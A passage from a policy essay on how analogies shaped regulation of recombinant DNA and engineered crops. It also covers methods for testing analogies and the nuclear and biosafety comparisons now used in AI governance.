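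The meeting also left out the ethics of altering human beings. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by the campaign site GMWatch (2025), wrote that it dealt with "the means, not the ends". The omission was partly deliberate, because Berg's group wanted an agreement within four days and was unlikely to reach one on the future of human genetics. A narrow agenda is defensible if another body takes up the remaining questions, but no such body existed in 1975.

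Companies were outside the rules too, because the NIH guidelines bound only institutions that took federal money. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977. Several would have covered companies, but none of the 16 reached a vote of the full House or Senate. In 1980 NIH offered companies a way to comply voluntarily. MIT scholar Robin Scheffler argues in OODA Loop's *Beneath the Biotech Boom* that the Asilomar principles suited academic research and that standards for industrial products came later.

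Local governments filled part of the gap. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, stopped work at the P3 and P4 levels while a board of residents studied the matter. The members, who included a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating-oil business, knew nothing about recombinant DNA at the start. After more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions. Aidinoff and Kaiser argue in *We've Been Here Before* that the board helped create public trust and that Cambridge became a centre of the biotechnology industry partly as a result. Harvard and MIT would have attracted companies anyway, but the board showed that lay people could judge laboratory safety sensibly. However, its members accepted the same comparison with infectious germs.

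Ecology was the gap that soon mattered most. Philippe Kourilsky, a French participant at Asilomar, regretted that no "ecologists with a global point of view" were there. Berg and colleagues acknowledged that scientists knew little about how laboratory bacteria survived outside the lab, and even less about whether new DNA would help or hinder them. The 1976 guidelines dealt with this by banning deliberate release. The ban was consistent with treating the organisms as germs, but it could not last once companies wanted to sell altered microbes and seeds to farmers.

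### Two comparisons for the open field

In 1983 NIH approved an outdoor test by Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos of the University of California, Berkeley. They had removed a gene from a bacterium that helps frost form on leaves, and planned to spray the altered bacteria on potato plants to crowd out the natural ones. Containment levels didn't help in judging the test, because the bacteria had to live outdoors to be useful. Campaigners sued, and in 1984 a federal judge halted the test because NIH had not properly assessed the environmental effects. The test went ahead in 1987, and the bacteria did not spread far.

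During the delay, scientists argued about what a released organism resembled. Many ecologists compared it with an introduced species, such as the gypsy moth or the kudzu vine in the United States. Most introduced species die out or do no harm, but a few become pests that nobody can remove. The ecologist Mark Williamson later proposed a rough rule that about one in ten introduced species that escape into the wild become established, and about one in ten of those become pests. If altered organisms behaved the same way, about one release in a hundred would cause serious trouble, and a series of safe tests would not show that the next one was safe.

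Developers preferred to compare altered plants with the products of ordinary breeding. Farmers and breeders have changed crops for thousands of years, and in the twentieth century they also crossed them with wild relatives and used radiation to cause random mutations. Few of the results were dangerous. Winston Brill of the biotechnology company Agracetus argued in *Science* in 1985 that adding one or two known genes should be at least as safe. *NGO war on biotechnology* makes the same case against later critics, accusing them of ignoring "millennia of experience with less precise methods".

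In 1987 the National Academy of Sciences largely sided with the developers. It concluded that recombinant DNA posed no unique hazards, and that regulators should assess the organism and the environment it would enter, not the method used to make it.

| | Introduced species | Crop breeding |
|---|---|---|
| What to expect | Usually no harm, occasionally a lasting pest | Problems that are rare, familiar and manageable |
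| Whom to ask | Ecologists | Plant breeders and agronomists |
| What to do | Review each release before it happens | Rely on field trials and existing farm and food law |
| Main weakness | A crop with one new gene is not a new species | Breeders could not give maize a gene from a bacterium |

The argument against comparing engineered organisms to invasive species rests on how species become invasive. An introduced species arrives with thousands of genes that already equip it to live in the wild, and it has often left its natural enemies behind. Engineered maize is still maize, growing where maize grew before, and it can't survive for long without a farmer. This objection is strong for maize but weak for grasses, trees, fish and bacteria, which survive well without people. A single gene can also have a large effect if it removes whatever was limiting a population.

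Breeding had a less reassuring history than its supporters suggested. In 1970 American growers had to give up a new potato, the Lenape, because it contained too much of a natural toxin. That same year a fungus destroyed about 15 per cent of the American maize crop, because breeders had given most of the country's maize the same inherited weakness. These were ordinary varieties that nobody had been required to test for such problems. One could therefore conclude from the comparison with breeding that regulators should have watched breeders more closely, but the developers drew the opposite lesson.

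Genetic engineers were more open to ecologists than this quarrel suggests. GMWatch's *Regal's brief history of biotech risk concerns* cites a 1991 survey of 430 scientists who worked with recombinant DNA, in which 72 per cent favoured asking ecologists for advice on safety.

### Judging the trait

In 1989 seven scientists, led by the microbial ecologist James Tiedje, proposed a way to resolve the argument in a report published by the Ecological Society of America. They agreed with the Academy that regulators should judge an organism by its traits, not by the technique used to make it. But they added that the new techniques could produce combinations of traits that breeding could not, so engineered organisms would often deserve closer scrutiny.

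They then listed the features that should raise or lower scrutiny. Regulators should ask, for example, whether the parent organism is already a weed or pest, whether it has wild relatives nearby that it can breed with, whether the new trait would help it survive, and whether anyone could remove it if something went wrong. Each question concerns a link in the causal chain leading to harm, so the list tests for structural similarity. Maize that tolerates a weedkiller would raise little concern about invasion in Iowa, where it has no wild relatives, but the same trait in a wind-pollinated grass would raise much more.

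With this list, regulators could use both comparisons. An organism that scored low on every feature was like an ordinary crop, and one that scored high was more like an introduced species. The list took more work to apply than either analogy and required ecological knowledge that scientists often lacked. It also came after the American government had chosen its legal categories.

### Fitting new organisms into old laws

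In June 1986 President Ronald Reagan's administration published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology. It declared that existing laws were enough, because the products of biotechnology were not fundamentally different from other products. Congress had written those laws for other things, so officials had to decide what each new organism would count as:

| Organism | Legal category | Agency |
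|---|---|---|
| Plant containing DNA from a plant pest | Possible plant pest | Department of Agriculture (USDA) |
| Plant that makes its own insecticide | Pesticide | Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) |
| Industrial microbe with genes from another genus | New chemical | EPA |
| Food from an engineered plant | Food | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) |
| Salmon with an added growth-hormone gene | New animal drug | FDA |

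Some of these categories were reasonable, but others fit poorly. Classifying a salmon as a drug let the FDA require evidence before the fish went on sale, but the agency's expertise was mainly in medicine and food, not in what happens when a fish escapes into a river. USDA could regulate most engineered crops only because scientists used a plant-infecting bacterium, *Agrobacterium*, to carry genes into them. Regulation therefore often depended on how a product was made, even though the framework was supposed to ignore this.

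The breeding analogy probably made this approach easier to defend but may not have caused it. The Reagan administration disliked new regulation and wanted American biotechnology companies to succeed, so it had reason to use existing laws whatever scientists thought the organisms resembled.

Regulators turned the comparison with breeding into a method for assessing food. In 1992 the FDA announced that it would treat food from engineered plants like food from other new plant varieties and let companies consult it voluntarily. The next year the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, recommended the principle of *substantial equivalence*, under which an assessor compares the new food's characteristics, including its levels of nutrients and natural toxins, with those of its conventional counterpart. If the two match except for one added protein,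 the assessor can concentrate on that protein.

Three British-based researchers, Erik Millstone, Eric Brunner and Sue Mayer, attacked the principle in *Nature* in 1999. They pointed out that nobody had specified how similar two foods had to be, and that a food's chemical composition does not reliably show whether it is toxic. Similarly, the Fort Dix flu virus's antigens had not reliably shown how deadly it was. Supporters replied that the principle was only a starting point for finding differences that needed testing. It worked that way in the 1990s, when a seed company added a Brazil nut protein to soya beans, tested it on blood from people with nut allergies, found that it caused a reaction and abandoned the product. But this depended on someone knowing that Brazil nuts cause allergies, and a protein that people had never eaten would be harder to judge.

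European governments decided which organisms to regulate by the technique used to make them. Under directives adopted in 1990, an organism needed authorisation if people had altered its genes in a way that does not happen naturally through mating or recombination. The rules exempted older ways of causing mutations, such as radiation, because of their long record of use. Officials can apply this kind of test without first predicting which traits will be dangerous, which is useful when a technology is new. But it is a poor guide to risk, because it can exempt a variety with hundreds of unknown mutations from radiation and still require review of a plant with one well-understood genetic change.

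European opinion then hardened, largely because of a food safety failure that did not involve engineered crops. In March 1996 the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from beef, after years of official assurances that it was safe. When the first large shipments of engineered American soya arrived that autumn, many Europeans compared them with this vivid case of experts being wrong about food. The beef case was relevant to how far they should trust officials, but it provided no evidence about soya.

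### What happened to the predictions

In 2016 a committee of the American National Academies reviewed about 900 studies of engineered crops and found no good evidence that food from them was less safe than other food. It also compared long-term trends in cancer and other diseases in the United States and Canada, where people had eaten such food since the mid-1990s, with those in western Europe, where they had eaten little of it. It found no differences that suggested harm. A small effect could easily go unnoticed in national trends, but the trends, chemical comparisons and animal studies together support what people had inferred from breeding, at least for the few traits that farmers had grown widely.

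The evidence on invasion is also mostly reassuring. The ecologist Michael Crawley and colleagues planted engineered and conventional versions of four crops in 12 British habitats and followed them for ten years. The engineered plants survived no better than the others, and nearly all of both kinds soon died out. But most of the engineered plants had traits, such as tolerance to a weedkiller, that don't help a plant survive where nobody sprays.

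The ecologists could still be right despite a good record so far. If one kind of release in a hundred produced a pest, there would still be about an 82 per cent chance that 20 different kinds would all be harmless. Companies have planted engineered crops over vast areas, but this experience covers few kinds of release, because most of that land has grown soya, maize, cotton or oilseed rape with one or both of the same two traits, tolerance to weedkillers and resistance to insects.

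Engineered genes did spread, as the ecologists had predicted. A survey of roadsides in North Dakota, published in 2011, found oilseed rape growing wild at nearly half the sites, and 80 per cent of the plants tested had an engineered gene for weedkiller tolerance. Creeping bentgrass, a grass for golf courses, caused more trouble. The Scotts company had engineered it to tolerate glyphosate, the most widely used weedkiller, and tested it in Oregon in 2003. Its pollen fertilised plants up to 21 kilometres away, and the grass later took hold along irrigation canals, where glyphosate could not kill it. It would have counted as a risk under the 1989 list, because it is a perennial with wind-blown pollen and wild relatives nearby.

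USDA's legal category proved less useful. In 2011 the department decided it had no authority over another glyphosate-tolerant grass from Scotts, a Kentucky bluegrass, because the company had inserted the genes with a gene gun and used no DNA from a plant pest. Anyone worried about escape would have had much the same questions about both grasses.

The most costly problem was herbicide-resistant weeds, and it had a cause that neither comparison had emphasised. Farmers began planting glyphosate-tolerant soya in 1996, and many came to rely on that one weedkiller year after year. The few weeds that could survive it multiplied. Resistant horseweed appeared in Delaware by 2000, and resistant Palmer amaranth, a much worse weed, appeared in Georgia a few years later. In most cases the weeds evolved resistance because farmers had killed off their competitors, not because they had picked up a gene from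 the crop.

Other weedkillers and insecticides offered a better analogy, because weeds had been evolving resistance to weedkillers since about 1970 and insects had been evolving resistance to insecticides since even earlier. Some scientists warned of resistance to glyphosate, but in 1997 researchers at Monsanto, which sold both glyphosate and the seeds, argued that it was unlikely because weeds had shown hardly any in more than 20 years of use. That record was a poor guide because, before the new crops arrived, farmers could not spray glyphosate over growing soya without killing it.

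Legal categories help to explain why regulators managed resistance better in insects than in weeds. The EPA classed crops that make their own insecticide as pesticides, and it already knew that insects become resistant to pesticides. So it required farmers to plant some ordinary maize or cotton nearby, where insects without resistance would survive and breed with any resistant ones. Insects still overcame some of these crops, but the 2016 committee judged that the policy had delayed resistance. USDA looked at weedkiller-tolerant crops mainly as possible plant pests, and a crop that encourages farmers to overuse a chemical is not a plant pest. The EPA regulated the weedkiller glyphosate but did not require a similar plan to delay resistance to it.

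### Gene editing

Since about 2012, scientists have been able to change a plant's DNA at a chosen point, often without leaving any DNA from another species. Many of these changes could also arise by chance or through ordinary breeding, so the comparison with breeding fits them much better than it fit maize with a bacterial gene.

American regulators mostly accepted it. In 2016 USDA decided that it did not need to regulate a mushroom edited to brown more slowly, because the mushroom contained no DNA from a plant pest. In 2020 the department replaced its old rules and exempted plants whose changes could also have been produced by conventional breeding. A federal court in California struck down the new rules in December 2024, finding that USDA had not adequately justified the exemptions, and the department went back to the old ones. An edited plant can therefore still avoid review because it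 contains no plant-pest DNA, whatever the edit does.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2018 that gene-edited plants came under the full rules for genetically modified organisms, because the exemption for older mutation methods rested on a long safety record that gene editing lacked. In 2023 the European Commission proposed treating some edited plants largely like conventional ones. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on a version of this in December 2025, but both still had to adopt it formally as 2026 began. Under the agreement, plants would qualify if they had no more than 20 changes of a kind that breeding could produce. Plants edited to tolerate weedkillers or to make a known insecticide would not qualify, however few changes they had.

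The second condition is close to what the ecologists recommended in 1989, because it depends on what the plant does. The limit of 20 changes is based only on how closely the plant resembles something a breeder might have made. A single change that lets a grass survive drought could have a larger effect outside the field than 20 that alter the colour and taste of a tomato.

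## Tests that could expose a poor analogy early

The ecologists' 1989 list gave regulators a way to check what an engineered plant resembled before deciding how to treat it. Historians, philosophers, forecasters and a public inquiry have proposed checks that also work for other analogies. These range from an exercise that takes a few minutes on paper to one that needs a team of outsiders and a government willing to listen to them.

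### Known, unclear and presumed

Richard Neustadt, who co-wrote the study of the swine flu programme, later set out a method with the historian Ernest May in *Thinking in Time* (1986). They advise officials to start with the present situation, before anyone proposes a policy, and to sort their beliefs about it into what they know, what is unclear and what they presume. The officials then take each past event that people are citing and list how it resembles the present and how it differs. For the Fort Dix virus in mid-March 1976, the lists might have looked like this:

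| List | Entries |
|---|---|
| Known | One death, 13 sick men and up to 500 infections, all at one camp; few people under 50 with antibodies |
| Unclear | Whether the virus would spread further; how many people it would kill if it did |
| Presumed | A new strain leads to a pandemic; this one could be as deadly as the 1918 virus |
| Likenesses to 1918 | Similar antigens; an early outbreak at an army camp |
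| Differences from 1918 | Antibiotics for bacterial pneumonia; time to make a vaccine |

The "presumed" list is the most useful, because inferences carried over from the analogy belong there. It should also include beliefs about the remedy. According to *Reflections*, the swine flu plan assumed that one dose per person would be enough and that Congress would not need to pass a law on liability. Both assumptions were wrong and delayed the programme. One senior health official said afterwards that spending a day around a table asking what could go wrong would have caught many of the problems.

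The method lists differences without showing which of them matter, and it relies on people noticing what they presume. British planners who believed that nobody could stop a pandemic would probably have listed that as something they knew.

### Tracing the cause

To find out which differences matter, an official has to ask what caused the outcome in the source case. The philosopher Mary Hesse worked on this problem in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963), using a comparison between gas molecules and billiard balls. Both move and collide, which is part of what she called the positive analogy. Billiard balls have colours and molecules don't, which is part of the negative analogy. The neutral analogy consists of features that nobody has yet checked in the target, and new predictions come from these features. Hesse also wanted the shared features to be causally connected, in the source case,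 to the feature being predicted.

Paul Bartha, another philosopher, sets two conditions for a good argument by analogy in *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010). The person making the argument must be able to state how the shared features are connected to the outcome in the source case. There must also be reason to think the same connection could hold in the target case, and no known difference between the cases in anything that connection depends on.

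An official can turn these ideas into a procedure called causal mapping:

1. Write the carried-over inference as one sentence.
2. Write down the chain of causes behind it in the source case.
3. Mark each link as positive, negative or neutral in the target.
4. Drop the inference if a link is negative, and look for evidence on any link that is neutral.

In November 1982, CDC reasoned by analogy with hepatitis B that blood might transmit AIDS. For this to be true, a donor's blood had to carry the agent, the donor had to feel well enough to give blood, and the recipient had to fall ill. The cases among haemophiliacs already supported the first condition. There was no evidence for or against the other two until CDC reported a suspected transfusion case that December.

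With swine flu, the official could not have completed the second step, because nobody could explain how the antigens of the 1918 virus had made it deadly. The inference about deaths therefore fails Bartha's first condition, although the inference about immunity meets it. Causal mapping can separate the two because it tests one inference at a time rather than the whole analogy.

However, this test requires an explanation of the source case, and a wrong explanation can pass it. In early 2020, a health official could have drawn a causal chain from large droplets to infection at close range, and most experts would have marked every link as positive.

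### What the remedy depends on

A remedy needs a separate check, because problems with similar causes can need different solutions. An official can complete the sentence "This worked because …" and then see whether the reason also holds for the new problem. Isolating SARS patients worked because they were most infectious when seriously ill, but in January 2020 nobody yet knew whether that was true of COVID-19 patients. The ozone treaty worked largely because the United States gained from cutting CFCs whatever other countries did, which was not true of cutting carbon dioxide.

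The first test should be whether the remedy worked. *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) describes how the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, by comparing the site only with Milford Haven in Wales, which it considered the most comparable port. Two researchers pointed out in 1986 that Milford Haven had not been operating long enough to show that it was safe. Ten years later, a supertanker ran aground near there and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

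The reason a remedy worked can be unclear even long afterwards. Barrett attributes the ozone treaty's success to its sanctions, Pielke to the arrival of substitutes, and Sunstein to the benefits to the United States. An official who believed Barrett would have tried to add sanctions to the climate treaty, while one who believed Pielke would have funded research into cheaper energy. When experts disagree, the safest course is to look for all the features they name. Climate policy in 1997 lacked all three, so officials could have seen that the analogy was poor without settling the argument.

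### Comparing rival source cases

An analogy is easier to question when there is another to compare it with. An official can take two source cases that suggest different policies and look for where their predictions differ, preferably on something that people can observe soon. In early 2020, comparisons with flu and SARS led to different predictions about whether contact tracing could stop a local outbreak, and health workers could check these in places that were already tracing. The test produces a short list of observations to make, so it is most useful early, while there is still time to make them.

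Britain had both source cases but kept them in separate programmes. To prevent this, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations* call on governments to assess a wider range of scenarios for each risk instead of relying on a single worst case. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) reports that Britain's pandemic scenario used to assume influenza and that planning now covers all five routes by which diseases spread.

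This is an improvement, since the route of infection is a structural feature, unlike the name of a virus. But it would not by itself have exposed the mistake in the 2011 strategy, because flu and SARS both spread mainly through the respiratory route. Planners still needed to ask why health workers had been able to stop SARS but not flu.

Two competing analogies can also miss the same problem. Genetically modified crops were compared both to crop breeding and to invasive species, but neither comparison drew attention to the risk that weeds would evolve resistance to the herbicide glyphosate.

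### Alexander's question

*Reflections* turns Russell Alexander's question about swine flu into a general test: "Which evidence would make us alter course to what?" A full answer includes a measurement, a threshold, a date and an alternative policy. For example, officials in March 1976 could have written that they would store the vaccine if no second outbreak had occurred anywhere by 1 September, including during the southern hemisphere's winter.

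The government did review the programme that June and July. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, later recommended fixed points for formal review. Neustadt and Fineberg agreed but thought reviewers also needed a record of what the original decision assumed. Without that record, reviewers can only ask whether a pandemic is still possible, which it always is.

Neustadt and Fineberg would have preferred officials to state probabilities, because advisers who agree on a policy may have different reasons for it. One might vote for vaccination because they expect a mild pandemic, and another because they think a pandemic is unlikely but could be terrible. A summer without cases should then worry the first adviser, who expected the virus to spread, more than the second. But the doctors involved disliked putting numbers on uncertain judgements, and Sencer and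 Cooper were proud of having refused to. Neustadt and Fineberg therefore suggested Alexander's question as the second-best option.

The question limits how long a bad analogy can last, though it doesn't reveal whether an analogy is good. The question works poorly if the evidence would arrive too late to act on, as Sencer feared with flu, or if nobody is looking for it, as with the satellite readings of Antarctic ozone that computers rejected. Officials can also choose a threshold that no evidence could reach. A fixed expiry date is harder to evade, and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommends reassessing the national emergency strategy at least every three years.

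### Forecasting from rated analogies

Green and Armstrong tested a more formal procedure, which they call structured analogies. An administrator writes a short, neutral description of the situation with a list of possible outcomes, and recruits at least five experts. Each expert describes as many similar cases as possible, lists how they resemble the target and differ from it, and rates their similarity from 0 to 10. The expert also matches each case to the closest outcome on the list. The administrator, not the expert, then forecasts the outcome matched to the highest-rated case.

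The method is meant to stop people from settling on the first analogy that supports their view. Green and Armstrong illustrate this with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, whose team was designing a school course in Israel and expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the most experienced member to recall other teams that had taken on similar projects. About 40 per cent of those teams had given up. The rest had taken at least seven years, and Kahneman's own team went on to take eight.

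For their experiment, Green and Armstrong disguised eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover and a quarrel between two countries over a dam. They asked experts to predict how each one ended, choosing from a list of three to six possible outcomes.

| How the forecast was made | Correct |
|---|---|
| Choosing at random | 28% |
| Experts' unaided judgement | 32% |
| Structured analogies, all forecasts | 46% |
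| Structured analogies, expert offered only one | 38% |
| Structured analogies, expert offered two or more | 56% |
| Two or more, with direct experience of the closest | 60% |

The administrator's rule was also more accurate than the experts' own conclusions. In 22 cases an expert predicted something that their own analogies didn't support. Only 25 per cent of those predictions were correct, while the rule would have got 45 per cent right. Pooling all the experts' analogies reduced accuracy to about 40 per cent, so the gain came from finding a close match rather than from averaging many loose ones.

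Neither experience nor confidence was a good guide to which experts to trust. Experts with five or more years in conflict management did slightly worse than the others. INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* describes another study of conflicts, in which experts were right in 28 per cent of the forecasts they felt confident about and 41 per cent of those they didn't.

These results are promising but limited. Eight conflicts is a small sample, and the method's success ranged from 8 per cent on the takeover to 92 per cent on the dam. Unaided experts did better than the method on the nurses' dispute. Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to the methods at random, so those who completed the longer questionnaire may have been more diligent. The 60 per cent figure comes from only 23 forecasts, and people who can recall two similar cases may know more about the subject.

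A later experiment used a simpler version, in which people made their own final forecasts. Litsiou, Polychronakis and Karami, in *Relative performance of judgemental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects*, asked business students how many of a disguised space mission's goals it would achieve. Among students who used unaided judgement, 23 per cent chose the right answer from five options, compared with 27 per cent of those who used analogies. When students discussed their analogies in groups, 57 per cent of the groups were right, whereas Green and Armstrong had found no benefit from collaboration. But the discussion may not explain the difference, because there were only about eight groups, most of their members had seen the question before, and they had two hours and an internet connection.

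The method is also harder to use for a new hazard than for a pay dispute. Thousands of pay disputes have known outcomes, but flu experts in 1976 had observations from only three pandemics. Asking more experts adds little information if they all cite 1918.

### Red teams

All these tests depend on someone being willing to raise an awkward point. Hallett recommends that each of Britain's four governments use *red teams*, groups from outside the civil service who look for faults in a plan. They examine the evidence for it, question its assumptions and suggest alternatives. Their findings should go directly to ministers. Some members should know the subject, and others should know nothing about it but be good at critical thinking. Oliver Letwin, a former minister, told the inquiry why an amateur can be useful. He said he should have asked whether the experts had considered the right questions,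 rather than whether they were wrong.

Hallett argues that officials, experts and ministers had reached a comfortable consensus that Britain was well prepared and that planning for flu would be enough. She argues that outsiders would have found this consensus easier to challenge because they had no careers to protect. Her argument is plausible, but the report bases it on reasoning and witnesses' support, not an experiment. Two witnesses denied that groupthink had harmed Britain's preparations.

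"Challenge groups" of outside experts had already reviewed the national risk assessments of 2014, 2016 and 2019, yet each assessment still had only one scenario for flu and one for SARS. Some of these groups had little say in what they examined. A red team can therefore fail as the advisory committees did, by answering only the questions officials give it.

Britain has partly adopted the idea. Ministers agreed that red teams are effective but did not commit to bringing in external ones, according to Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*. The UK Government (2025) planned a pilot for that autumn and a wider service by autumn 2026. In 2026 a dedicated team examined all 23 capabilities that the government relies on in an emergency, with support from the Government Office for Science, which is itself part of the government. In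 January 2026 Scotland was still developing its own capacity (Scottish Government, *UK Covid-19 Inquiry* update, 2026).

The British team checked whether the country was ready for scenarios that officials had already chosen. Such a team could find every gap in a flu plan without asking whether the next disease will resemble flu. Separate expert panels review the scenarios, and the Cabinet Office tried out independent panels on preparedness in December 2025. Those panels will be more useful for exposing poor analogies if they are free to propose a source case that nobody in government has considered.

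### The tests applied to past cases

The table below applies the tests to earlier comparisons, using only facts available at the time. A "warning" means a test would have raised a doubt that later proved justified, and a "false alarm" means it would have cast doubt on a sound inference.

| Comparison | What people could have known | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Swine flu with 1918 (1976) | Similar viruses had caused only mild illness in the 1920s | Warning from causal mapping about the expected deaths |
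| AIDS with hepatitis B (1982) | Different symptoms and no known virus, but the same groups at risk | False alarm from a list of differences; causal mapping supports the comparison |
| Any pandemic with flu (2011–19) | Tracing and isolation had stopped SARS | Warning from rival source cases |
| COVID-19 with SARS (January 2020) | Nobody knew when patients became infectious | Warning from the remedy check about fever screening; false alarm if officials had delayed tracing |
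| COVID-19 with droplet diseases (March 2020) | Floating particles also infect people mostly at close range | Warning from rival source cases, such as measles |
| Ozone loss with a cloth wearing thin (to 1985) | Models predicted slow, steady loss | Missed, unless Alexander's question had led someone to look for very low readings |
| CFCs with acid rain (1985) | Sulphur leaves the air in days, but CFCs last for decades | Warning from causal mapping that delay would do more harm |
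| Climate treaty with ozone treaty (1988–97) | Almost every industry used fossil fuels, with few cheap substitutes | Warning from the remedy check |
| Altered bacteria with dangerous germs (1975) | K-12 rarely passed its plasmids to other gut bacteria | Warning from causal mapping that the danger was probably smaller |
| Engineered crops with bred crops (1986) | Breeders could not give maize a bacterial gene; some crops had wild relatives nearby | False alarm about food from a list of differences; warning from causal mapping about grasses; resistant weeds missed |

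The last column omits structured analogies and red teams because their results depend on who takes part. A red team of hospital bacteriologists at Asilomar would probably have questioned the danger from K-12, but a team of molecular biologists might not have.

The false alarms would all have come from rejecting a comparison because of a difference or a gap in knowledge, without asking which inference it affected. AIDS and hepatitis B attack different parts of the body, but that doesn't affect whether gloves protect a nurse. With COVID-19 the gap in knowledge was real, but officials who waited to fill it before tracing anyone would have lost the weeks when tracing was easiest.

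In several cases people gave the warning at the time, including Lynn's staff in 1976, Anderson and Smith at Asilomar, and the experts behind Britain's SARS scenario. They already had the idea, so a formal test might have helped them mainly by obliging someone to answer them. But a warning is useful only if there is something better to do. The negotiators of 1985 could have understood that CFCs accumulate and still have failed to get a stronger treaty.

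### Famous cases and hindsight

The table can't show how accurate the tests are. Most of these analogies are well known because something went wrong or an inquiry examined them. Officials also make many comparisons that nobody writes about because they work well enough, and a test that cast doubt on many of those would be a nuisance.

How far a test's warnings can be trusted depends on how common misleading analogies are. Suppose, for illustration, that officials use 100 analogies, of which 20 are seriously misleading. A test that catches 80 per cent of the misleading ones and wrongly flags 30 per cent of the sound ones would raise 16 justified warnings and 24 false alarms, so three in five warnings would be wrong. If half the analogies were misleading, as they might be in a collection of famous failures, the same test would raise 40 justified warnings and 15 false alarms, and would look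 far more reliable.

Hindsight is a separate problem. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of obscure historical events and told some of them how the events had ended. Those people judged the ending they were given more predictable than others did. Anyone who fills in a table like the one above already knows that the mild flu of the 1920s deserved attention and can pick it out from hundreds of other facts about flu, which an adviser in March 1976 could not do. Neustadt and Fineberg admit that they selected among imperfect recollections "with the benefit of hindsight".

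A fairer trial would use disguised cases, as Green and Armstrong did. Researchers could give people the documents available up to a certain date, mix famous failures with ordinary successes, and count false alarms as well as correct warnings. Governments could also record the analogies they are using now and the predictions drawn from them, then score those predictions later.

### Tests that can reject anything

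Any two events differ in some way, so someone who dislikes a policy can always find a difference and reject the analogy. Blood bankers in 1983 could have dismissed the comparison with hepatitis B because nobody had found an AIDS virus. People can also make two cases seem alike by describing them vaguely. The label "new influenza threat" fits both swine flu and the 1918 pandemic, but it also fits the milder pandemics of 1957 and 1968.

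Two rules make this harder. People who point to a difference between the cases should have to name the inference it undermines and explain how. They should also have to put their own comparison through the same test. In 1983, critics of blood screening compared the CDC's proposals with its earlier swine flu programme, and they would have struggled to meet the second rule.

### When a poor analogy beats none

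An official who rejects every analogy still has to decide what to do, and may fall back on habit or an unstated comparison. In Green and Armstrong's experiment, experts who were asked for analogies but could think of none were right 34 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for forecasts from a single analogy. One analogy may be slightly better than none, but the difference is too small to justify much confidence in it.

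The harm from being wrong matters more than that small difference. A weak analogy can be a good enough reason to act if the action requires few resources, is easy to reverse and is likely to err on the side of safety. Nurses who wore gloves because AIDS might spread like hepatitis B would have lost very little if it didn't. The containment rules from Asilomar were easy to relax later. Vaccinating a whole country or abandoning contact tracing needs better support, because the harm from either is hard to undo.

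A poor analogy can still lead to useful questions. Someone who compared COVID-19 with SARS in January 2020 would have wanted to know when patients became infectious, which was the right question. The comparison would have suggested the wrong answer, but an official who had recorded the link as neutral would have known to check.

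## Which analogies shape AI governance now

Companies, legislators and researchers have already borrowed remedies for AI from several older technologies, mostly without testing the comparison first. Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies in *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* and sorted them by whether they describe what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for or what side effects it has. Many of them, such as AI as a brain or a mirror to humanity, imply no particular policy.

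The comparisons that matter most for governance are with things an institution already oversees. People who compare AI with uranium or drugs can point to the agencies that inspect uranium or approve drugs. Maas adds that the choice of institution affects which problems people think need solving. For example, those who want a body like the IPCC for AI imply that governments mainly lack agreed science.

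### Nuclear weapons and nuclear power

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case, which she finds dominant in proposals about catastrophic risk. Nuclear technology also has both civilian and military uses, and the rivalry between the United States and China reminds many people of the Cold War. But "the nuclear analogy" covers several source cases, and people take different policies from each:

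| Part of nuclear history | What people propose for AI |
|---|---|
| The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs | A government-led programme to build advanced AI |
| American plans of 1946 for international control | An international monopoly over key resources such as computing power |
| The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | An agency that sets standards and checks that countries follow them |
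| Controls on uranium and plutonium | Controls on advanced chips |
| Mutual assured destruction | Threats to disable a rival's AI infrastructure if it seeks dominance |
| President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" | "Chips for Peace", in which members regulate AI at home, share its benefits and restrict supplies to outsiders |
| Safety rules for nuclear power | A duty on developers to show that risks stay below a set limit |

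Knowing that an official compares AI with nuclear weapons doesn't tell us which policy the official wants. People who are thinking of the Manhattan Project want their own country to develop AI first, while people who are thinking of the 1946 plans for international control of atomic energy want no country to own the technology.

In 2023 Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI proposed something like the IAEA for the most advanced AI systems. Most of the analyses of this idea that Hatz reviewed stress its limits. The IAEA has had trouble enforcing its own rules, software is harder to monitor than nuclear material, and governments do not agree about the risks of AI the way they agreed about the risks of the bomb after Hiroshima.

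Partly because of these problems, some researchers want to adopt the idea of controlling a scarce ingredient without copying the agency. Chips are physical objects, and only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. In 2024, Girish Sastry and colleagues compared chips with uranium and listed the comparison's limits. Chips give off no radiation for an inspector to detect. Anyone who obtains a trained model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) can copy them, which nobody can do with uranium.

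### Safety levels from the laboratory

In September 2023 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a Responsible Scaling Policy with AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which required stricter safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities. ASL-1 was for models with very basic abilities, such as chess-playing bots. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, an announcement from October 2024, describes the levels as "inspired by Biosafety Levels", the laboratory grades that correspond to P1 to P4 in the 1976 guidelines.

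Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) still contained the company's central promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. That month, Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. They include programs that screen conversations for help with chemical or biological weapons, and stronger security against theft of the model.

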